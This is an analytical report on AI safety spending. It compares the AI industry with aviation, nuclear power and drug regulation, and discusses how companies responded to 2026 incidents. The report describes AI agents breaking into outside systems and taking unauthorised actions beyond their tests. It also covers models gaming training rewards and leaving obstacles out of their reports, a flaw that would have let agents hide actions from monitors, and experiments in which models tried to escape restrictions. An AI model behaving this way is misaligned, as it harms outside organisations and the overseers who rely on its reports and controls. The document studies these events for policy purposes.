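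The same problem arises with jet engines and with drug trials that test safety and effectiveness together. Safety work and product work probably overlap most on faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that ignores instructions. A model that behaves well in ordinary use but could help someone make a weapon may sell just as well as a safer one, so product spending is a poor substitute for work on severe risks.

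Spending and staff counts can leave out the safety work that AI systems now do. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Finding that many without AI would have taken many more people. A $100,000 grant may also pay for more experiments than it did in 2024 if an AI system writes the code.

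However, AI systems speed up the rest of AI research too. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, although its own models made the ratings. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 people making its models more capable. If AI doubles everyone's output, the company does twice as much safety work, but the ratio of safety work to capability work is still one to ten. Automation helps safety keep pace only if it speeds up safety research more than other research.

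The opposite may be more likely. When researchers try to make a model better at mathematics, they can check its answers and see at once whether they succeeded. It is much harder to check whether a model would behave well in an untested situation, so people may have to review more of the work. Finding security flaws is a favourable case because an engineer can usually confirm that a flaw is real.

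Spending can also overstate how much safety work is being done. Coefficient Giving has encouraged the organisations it supports to ask for more computing power and for higher salaries to compete for talent. More computing power allows more experiments, but a pay rise for someone who already works on safety adds to spending without adding to the work. The funder says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, much as the AEC couldn't find enough qualified reviewers in the 1960s. If the number of researchers continues to grow by about 40 percent a year while grants triple, much of the new money will probably go to higher pay, computing power and work that hasn't started yet.

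## Have AI incidents raised spending on safety?

AI companies responded to the 2026 security incidents within weeks by pausing some training and adding monitoring, but the budget of the US government's AI testing centre hadn't changed by November. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers was widely reported as a response, but it had begun months before anyone knew of the incidents. The companies haven't published enough to show how much more they now spend on safety.

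### What happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could tell that an AI system was responsible but not which one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. It later said that the main one was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

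Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began checking the records of its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months, as US Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

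An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Which responses count as safety spending?

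The responses varied widely in cost, and some may have cost almost nothing. The table shows the status of each as of mid-November. It includes METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

| Response | Kind of cost | Temporary or lasting? | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | Staff | Temporary; most teams had finished by early summer | None; Anthropic's own account |
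| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Work forgone | Temporary; most had resumed by 31 August | None; Anthropic's own account |
| OpenAI pauses training twice | Work forgone | Temporary; resumed on 1 October | None; OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Work forgone | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | The new release is public |
| OpenAI expands monitoring | Computing and staff | Meant to last | METR and Redwood found weaknesses but hadn't verified the repairs |
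| Anthropic adds automatic blocking | Computing and staff | Meant to last; still being extended | None; Anthropic's own account |
| METR reviews Anthropic's incidents | Outside evaluators | Planned on 31 August | None by that date |
| White House accord | Promises | No expiry or enforcement that would settle it | The government hasn't said how it will monitor the promises |
| US testing centre | Public money | Still $10 million a year | Public budget figures |

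Only money spent on staff, computing and evaluators' time clearly counts as safety spending. Pausing a training run may cost a company a great deal, but the pause itself doesn't fund work to prevent harm. Similarly, grounding the 737 MAX protected passengers while investigators worked, but the cost of the grounding was separate from the cost of fixing the aircraft.

### The engineers Anthropic moved in April

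Anthropic reassigned the 150 engineers in early April, more than three months before OpenAI's disclosure, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* instead presents the move as part of Anthropic's response to the incidents. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved the engineers to security, reliability and privacy, shifted some researchers to safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

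If 150 engineers spent three months on this, and each cost the company $500,000 a year (an assumption), the cost was

150 × 0.25 × $500,000 = about $19 million

That is nearly twice what the US testing centre receives in a year. But part of the work was on reliability and privacy, so not all of the money would count as spending on severe risks.

Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April. These environments are tasks that a model practises, earning rewards for success. Some could be passed by cheating, and Anthropic was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and returned those to use only after repairing them. In February, it had already discarded three days of training after seeing a model exploit its rewards.

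All this looks like an increase made in anticipation of incidents. The first of Anthropic's three incidents also happened in April, but the company didn't discover it until July, so it can't have prompted the work. However, Anthropic wrote this account after the incidents, when it had good reason to emphasise what it had done beforehand.

Anthropic admits that the earlier work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies, and all three incidents took place in another company's test environment. Before Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had likewise spent heavily on large pipe breaks and too little on small leaks. In both cases, people had spent money to reduce a danger they foresaw, but the failures occurred in a part of the system they had neglected.

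In November, nearly four months after it found the incidents, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security. That move is better evidence of a reaction, at least in its timing. If these employees too return to their old jobs once they meet a set of criteria, a yearly staff count could miss them entirely.

### Pauses measured in days and weeks

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored these abilities in a limited form fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced these changes on 18 August,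 the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks, becoming the second leading AI company to do so. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments remained paused until staff could review them by hand or the company had improved its monitoring.

OpenAI's second pause followed the September incident and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which the company says it fixed before resuming on 1 October. This work counts as safety spending, and the pause gave staff time to do it.

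These stoppages were short compared with the one after Three Mile Island, when the NRC took about 17 months to issue another full-power licence. But the NRC was a regulator deciding for a whole industry, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone and could resume whenever they were satisfied.

The shelved release also caused only a short delay. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited at most about seven extra weeks for a new version. OpenAI may have lost some sales, but it could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

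### Monitoring that may last

Before July, OpenAI monitored some of its most powerful models, but not every training run or test in which they used tools. Its new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic detectors monitor each model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough and expensive checks. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

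OpenAI had another reason to expand its monitoring. On 7 August it concluded from preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its own risk framework, and it then extended the monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September. Part of the increase was therefore a precaution based on tests of the next model, and OpenAI would probably have had to strengthen its monitoring even without the attack.

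Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. This is an outside guess and excludes salaries, but it suggests that the computing for one investigation may have cost as much as running the US government's testing centre for a year.

By November OpenAI had also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). GPT-6.2 came with tighter limits on hacking-related requests, which OpenAI admits make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. No budget would record this loss of usefulness, although it is a sacrifice made for safety. But when reporting on their work, the new models also more often left out obstacles they had met, and in early tests they were easier to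 persuade to break their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and was still investigating the omissions.

Outside checks give some reason for caution about the monitoring. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

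This is the most useful outside evidence about any company's response, but it depends heavily on the access the company allows. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them. The FAA's designees also relied on the companies whose work they checked, but the FAA could overrule them, whereas METR and Redwood can only publish what they find.

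### Public money stayed at $10 million

The US testing centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore fell slightly after inflation while the industry grew many times larger. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's budget at almost six times the American one. In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Associated Press also reported the $10 million figure and put it at about an eighth of the British budget. These ratios imply a British budget of about $60 million to $80 million a year.

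Congress was already considering an increase before the attack. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill provides $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise that to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody knew exactly what the centre would need. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, he told a hearing that the attack showed how urgent the centre's work was and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. The president's science adviser agreed that the centre could use more money.

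A proposal was therefore ready when the incident happened, much as Edward Curtis's aviation study was under way when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. After that collision, though, officials obtained money for new radars within weeks. The Senate's spending plan for fiscal year 2027, released in November, had $1.1 billion for the centre's parent agency. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the plan, doesn't list the centre separately, so it doesn't show whether the centre would get more. Even if Obernolte's bill became law, Congress would still have to approve the money.

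More money might not quickly produce more testing. The science adviser told the July hearing that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more at a company. The administration also removed the centre's director in April, within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some observers told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more funding, but critics feared the move would let politics influence its findings.

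### Laws signed before and after the attack

On 6 July, days before the Hugging Face attack, Illinois signed a law requiring audits of AI companies. Yearly figures alone would probably make the law look like a reaction to the attack, because both happened in the same year. The audits don't begin until 2028, so most of the compliance cost is still to come.

California's governor signed two AI bills in September. The incidents may have helped them, but the dates alone don't show that, since legislatures often work on a bill for months before a governor signs it. The bill that became the 1938 drug law had been before Congress for more than four years when the sulfanilamide deaths changed it. Showing that the incidents had a similar effect would require comparing the California bills before and after July.

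The White House accord of 29 September followed the incidents more closely. President Trump called for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control. The Associated Press also links a series of policy changes to the resignation of an Anthropic engineer who warned about the dangers of AI, so the attacks may not have been the main cause. The accord is voluntary, and a promise under it to hire auditors will count as safety spending only once a company pays them.

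In February, however, Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Six months later it announced that it had paused some training, so dropping the pledge didn't prevent a pause. But without such a pledge, a company may decide not to pause, particularly if a competitor is ahead.

### Were these warning shots?

The incidents seem to fit the definition of a warning shot. They showed that AI agents could break into other organisations' systems without being told to, and the damage was small enough for companies to keep working and change their methods. Obernolte treated the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot when he used it to argue for a larger testing centre.

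Earlier warnings had much less effect. Weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Similar malfunctions at other plants had also gone unheeded before the Three Mile Island accident. One difference is that OpenAI's warning spread very quickly once it was public. Anthropic started searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents it might otherwise never have noticed. Reading old test records is cheap compared with training a model, so a small amount of spending produced a valuable result.

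People can still disagree about whether the main problem in the incidents was badly configured tests or the models' own behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and in one case a fictional target shared its name with a real website. Companies can fix much of the configuration problem with better isolation and a checklist, but fixing the models' behaviour would take long and uncertain research, which costs much more.

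Anthropic blames its models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It says the models may also have interpreted evidence that the internet was real in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated. To test one possible cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

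The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can make a model much more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the spring clean-up worked, because the process that produced the public models still let some flawed environments through, and Anthropic ran the test itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks before release did not reveal such severe problems. It has since added tests for them, but a company that expands only those tests may again be preparing only for the kind of accident that has already happened.

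### Faster than earlier industries, but too soon to measure

OpenAI announced its expanded monitoring four weeks after disclosing the attack. Only a few responses in the older industries came that quickly. One was the order for ground-proximity alarms after the 1974 crash near Dulles, and airlines then had to install them in each aircraft. Funding for the FDA's surveillance office did not double until more than three years after the Vioxx withdrawal. An AI company can change its software without taking a fleet out of service or asking Congress for money, but it can reverse the change as easily, because no rule requires OpenAI to keep using computing power for monitoring.

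The size of the increase is much harder to compare. Funding for the aviation agency rose by 179 percent in the three years after the Grand Canyon collision, but there are no comparable figures over time for OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that safety used 6 percent of its research computing in the week ending 20 July, just before the company began looking for incidents, so that estimate could serve as a baseline. A second estimate made in the same way would show whether safety's share had risen. The total amount of computing used for safety could still grow even if its share did not, because Anthropic was buying more computing power.

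Four or five months is long enough to see that companies changed how they work, but too short to judge whether the spending will last or whether governments will add to it. After the Vioxx withdrawal, the surveillance office's funding fell at first, and the increase came more than a year later. The first federal budget that officials can draft from the start with the AI incidents in mind is for fiscal year 2028, though Congress could add money for AI testing sooner, as it did for air traffic control within six months of the 2025 Washington collision.

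## How much of the three histories applies to AI?

AI differs from aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals mostly in ways that make safety spending more likely to lag. It is also growing faster, so safety spending can fall much further behind in the same time. If AI companies' capital spending kept growing by 77 percent a year and safety spending stayed flat, the safety ratio would halve in about 15 months. In American aviation in the 1960s, the ratio took about five years to halve.

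### What people borrow from older industries

Some writers use the older industries only to judge how much money oversight needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from a British research body, accepts that there is "no perfect analogue for AI" but argues that if AI becomes as important as the government expects, overseeing it will need resources similar to those of existing regulators. In 2022 Britain's aviation regulator spent about £140 million and had 1,270 staff, its medicines regulator £120 million and 1,177 staff, and its nuclear regulator £90 million and 671 staff. The government had committed a one-off £100 million to its AI task force over 18 months, or about £67 million a year. The regulators' budgets are a reasonable guide to what it costs to oversee a mature industry, but they don't show how long the money takes to arrive.

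Others treat the histories as a pattern to avoid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, observes that many industries introduced rigorous independent checks only after serious incidents, and calls for AI to make the same progress without a catastrophe. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* describes a measure that AI companies could copy cheaply. In 1978 an airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people, after communication among the crew broke down. Airlines then developed training in teamwork and leadership that is now compulsory for flight crews. AI companies could adopt similar training at once, because it deals with how people work together rather than with aircraft.

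*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues for regulating AI before its harms spread, and says that aviation rules contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in safety. That figure is weak evidence for what new AI rules would achieve, because jets and earlier investment in radar probably explain much of the improvement in the 1960s, when the FAA's funding barely grew.

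Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies don't cut safety to beat one another to market. The three authors, all then at OpenAI, think the most plausible reason is that regulation, industry standards, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, and a race could proceed as follows:

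1. One company spends less on testing so that it can release a system sooner.
2. Its rivals expect to fall behind and cut their own testing.
3. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but all of their systems are riskier.

Every company might have preferred to keep testing. Askell and colleagues' argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may be wrong, since later entrants often do better. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they consider a worst case. The drug record supports their explanation in one respect, since companies didn't have to test a drug's safety until the 1938 Act.

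Critics say AI is too different for such comparisons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons. The objections she found include that software is harder to detect than nuclear material, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about AI's risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) tries to avoid some of these objections by comparing AI with nuclear power stations instead of weapons.

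Hatz replies that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ, for example by showing that a policy which worked for one would fail for the other. This is a good argument for using history to learn how safety spending rises, but it doesn't justify predicting how many years a lag in AI would last, because that requires the industries to be alike. Three industries, studied mostly in one country, are also a very small sample.

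### Why growth makes delay more expensive

Suppose that activity is multiplied by *g* each year and safety spending by *s*. After *L* years, the safety ratio has been multiplied by

(s / g)^L

Between 1962 and 1968, American passenger-miles grew by about 16.6 percent a year and FAA funding by about 1.2 percent. The ratio was therefore multiplied by

(1.012 / 1.166)^6 = 0.43

which is a fall of 57 percent. Four large technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77 percent in 2026. At that rate, with safety spending completely flat, the results would be

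after two years: (1 / 1.77)^2 = 0.32, a fall of 68 percent

after six years: (1 / 1.77)^6 = 0.033, or about one thirty-first of the starting ratio

The same formula gives the time it takes for the ratio to halve, which makes the industries easier to compare.

| Industry and period | Activity, growth per year | Safety spending, growth per year | Time for the ratio to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sales and FDA drug budget, 1980–2006 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 21 years |
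| Passenger-miles and FAA funding, 1962–1968 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 4.9 years |
| Reactor caseload and regulatory staff, 1965–1970 | 48% | 8% | 2.2 years |
| AI capital spending, if safety spending were flat | 77% | 0% | 1.2 years |

The AI figures are an illustration rather than a forecast. Six years of such growth would take the four companies' capital spending from $410 billion in 2025 to more than $12 trillion a year, so the growth almost certainly can't last that long. Safety spending is also growing. Foundations expected their grants to triple in 2026, although the US government's testing centre has had the same budget for three years.

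Growth in safety spending that would be fast in another industry might still be too slow for AI. The number of people working on AI safety grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. If safety spending grew at that rate and capital spending grew by 77 percent a year, the ratio of safety spending to capital spending would fall by 37 percent in two years.

Governments don't necessarily respond faster when an industry grows faster. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes how, after the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, the NRC began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980. Funding for the FDA's surveillance office took more than three years to double after the Vioxx withdrawal. If activity grew 77 percent a year, it would rise 5.5-fold in three years, and doubling the safety budget would leave the ratio of spending to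 activity at only 36 percent of its original level. Restoring the ratio completely would take 5.5 times the original budget and probably many more specialists. The AEC couldn't find enough specialists in the 1960s even for a smaller increase.

This problem mainly affects public budgets and rules. AI companies can add monitoring within weeks, as OpenAI did in 2026, but they can also remove it.

### Six points of comparison

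No single industry is the best match for AI. The closest one changes with the question.

| Condition | Closest industry | Likely effect on AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that people can see and trace to the product | Drugs | Arrives later |
| Frequent failures that the industry survives | Aviation, so far | Arrives earlier |
| An existing regulator | Drugs before 1938, though the FDA already had inspectors | Arrives later |
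| Customers who can refuse the product | Nuclear power | Lower |
| A known engineering basis for safety | Drugs | Harder to spend well |
| Competition between countries | Nuclear power | Lower, except on security |

Harm from AI may be much harder to recognise than an airliner crash, which has a known date, place and list of victims. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients by different means in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and much of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. The scenario is invented, and Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, but heart attacks caused by Vioxx were hard to recognise for much the same reason. Software has one advantage over drugs, because it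 can keep a record of what it did. Anthropic found three break-ins by searching its old test records, whereas doctors had no similar record showing which heart attacks Vioxx had caused.

Aviation, nuclear power and drugs all had a government agency with legal powers before the booms examined here. Safety spending still lagged, but Congress had an agency it could fund after an accident. American AI companies can release a model without a licence, much as drug companies could sell a drug without approval before 1938. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks governments know more than they claim, because regulators in other industries already demand evidence before sale and manage uncertain risks. Askell and colleagues are less hopeful because they argue that regulating AI requires detailed technical knowledge and that companies can generally move to another country if they dislike the rules.

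A customer who distrusts an AI company can often switch to another, but few customers can judge which model is safer. Askell and colleagues compare this with aviation software, which passengers can't inspect either. But AI is more like nuclear power than aviation in that many of the people at risk aren't customers.

Damage to the whole industry's reputation might partly make up for this. Nuclear accidents did so much damage that they strengthened anti-nuclear movements in other countries, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Reactor owners responded by creating INPO, their own inspection body, which works closely with the industry's mutual insurer. Askell and colleagues think high shared losses are one of five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety. But most utilities in 1979 sold power at regulated prices and weren't racing one another, whereas an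 AI company may gain customers when a rival has an accident.

Engineers can calculate the load on a wing and then test one until it breaks, but a large AI model has too many possible inputs to check, and its internal workings are hard to interpret. AI safety therefore depends heavily on trials of the finished product, as drug safety does. But a drug stays the same after approval, while AI companies replace their models every few months and have to test each new one. Trials also miss problems. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its pre-release checks had missed severe ones. AI may need more safety spending per product than aviation, but doubling the budget may not reduce the danger by much if nobody knows which tests to pay for.

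Competition between countries shaped civilian nuclear power during the Cold War. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the rush to use AI for military purposes is already leading developers to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones and to accept lower standards. Rivalry probably raises spending on protecting models from foreign spies, but that spending does little to stop a model from causing an accident. Hatz also models a technology race in which safety spending can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

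Aviation had a partial remedy because airliners land in other countries, which gives each government a direct interest in the others' safety standards. AI agents can also cause harm across borders, but rival governments may be unwilling to share what they know about controlling these agents. A study in Hatz's review, of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

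### Will visible danger bring money in time?

Some people think governments will act on AI without waiting for a disaster. *Warning shots a theory*, a blog post written after the Hugging Face attack, argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and the September 2001 attacks are the wrong comparison. Politicians could wait for those because their own lives weren't clearly at risk, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they understand the danger, they should therefore treat it like a possible war. The post's best historical example is the atomic bomb, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

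That example supports only part of the argument. Governments did spend heavily before the first explosion, but on building the bomb. A frightening demonstration of what AI can do might likewise persuade a government to invest more in AI, and the safety ratio could then fall even if safety spending rose.

Reactor research is a more encouraging case, because officials asked for more money after a worrying test and well before Three Mile Island. But much of that money arrived after utilities had ordered most of their reactors. Hatz reports a similar concern from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb programme. Ord argues against leaving AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because rivals would probably be close behind by then and the leading developer would have little time for safety research.

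Elmore doubts that even a real disaster would help much by itself. She thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have an appropriate next step. She cites an Anthropic experiment that observed deceptive behaviour. She says AI safety researchers had agreed that this kind of behaviour would be a reason to stop, but when it appeared, they argued about whether it counted. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the related worry that people now rely on such poor sources of information that they may no longer respond to warnings as they once did.

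Elmore's view, as a reply to her post points out, is close to the political scientists' theory that a disaster helps reformers who have a proposal ready. The reply adds that using such a moment well takes a lot of preparation. If so, Elmore and the optimists disagree more about whether enough people are prepared for a disaster than about what one can do. The larger testing centre that Congress was already considering in June 2026 is an example of such preparation, although its funding still wasn't secure in November, after the July attack.

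Climate change is a discouraging precedent. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that governments had decades of evidence that people were warming the planet, but chose to treat the problem as a research question instead of regulating. The harm was too gradual to date to a single day, and some harms from AI may be too.

Stopping AI development may require much more evidence than paying for safety does. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning convincing if more than half of policymakers would then want to stop AI development. In a study it describes, sceptics said their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The post presents this as disappointing, since 1 percent might not persuade anyone to stop. But Charles Jones calculates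 that a 1 percent risk of death over two decades could justify spending 5 percent of national output a year on safety.

### Could the first disaster be too large to learn from?

Airlines learned from crashes because the industry survived each one. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting to see which AI systems fail is dangerous if a failure could be irreversible. They expect that risk to grow as systems become more capable and more widely relied on. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* quotes a researcher who said that seeing an AI system take control of a data centre would change their mind, but responds that this would probably be too late.

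The case against this fear is that smaller failures have already happened. AI systems broke into several organisations in 2026, and the companies had time to investigate and change their methods. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system might attempt something dangerous but fail to complete it. Companies train new models often, which gives them repeated chances to find a fault while its effects are still limited.

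A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *q* be the chance that any one serious failure is too large to recover from. If *q* is 5 percent, the chance that the first ten failures are all survivable is

0.95^10 = 0.60

If *q* is 20 percent, the chance is only 0.11. American airlines had 77 accidents in 1963, and the industry survived every one, so *q* was close to zero for aviation. Nobody knows the value of *q* for AI, but it probably rises as models improve. If it does, the mild incidents of 2026 are weak evidence about how a much more capable system would fail. Some warnings before a very large disaster seem likely, but they may be few and may differ from the disaster.

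Small failures can also make people less careful. In a comment quoted under Elmore's post, the writer Gwern argues that a near miss looks harmless almost by definition, because nothing terrible happened. Some people conclude that it was a close call, while others conclude that the danger was exaggerated. If companies patch each fault and carry on, everyone may get used to faults that would once have alarmed them.

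Aviation avoided some of this by making investigation routine. The National Transportation Safety Board can visit a crash site, read maintenance records and interview staff, and the FAA then decides whether to change the rules. Anonymous reporting also helps. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) warns that people might otherwise hesitate to come forward. Outside reviewers of AI incidents still depend on companies for access. A permanent investigator with legal powers would cost very little compared with training a leading model, and it would help people learn more from each survivable failure.

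### When a warning leads to the wrong spending

Even a prompt response can address the wrong danger. American reactor research focused mainly on large pipe breaks before the small leak at Three Mile Island, and Congress paid for explosives detectors after a TWA airliner exploded, probably by accident.

Within days, people drew competing lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes one expert who saw it as evidence of catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the models as "rogue". She said they had a faulty reward for a task people had given them, and that few people understand the limits of the closed environments used for such tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the attack proved that AI safety needs open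 collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders.

Each explanation suggests a different use of the money. Khlaaf's supports spending on better test environments and better rewards, Delangue's on more tools for defenders, and the fear of catastrophe on long-term research into controlling models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Delangue said his company had "long believed" the lesson he drew, which also suits a business built on sharing models. Senator Kefauver similarly used the thalidomide scandal to help a bill already before Congress. A lesson that suits the person drawing it can still be correct, but officials should check it against the investigation before committing large sums.

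Deliberate tests might provide warnings without the harm of an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could set up controlled scenarios to convince people of a danger, and calls for historical case studies of which warnings led to effective change. The Idaho cooling experiments of 1970 and 1971 were roughly this kind of test. They revealed a serious gap in engineers' knowledge, hurt nobody and helped bring in a great deal of research money. But a test can reveal only the kind of failure its designers thought to examine, and the Idaho designers were studying a sudden, severe loss of coolant.
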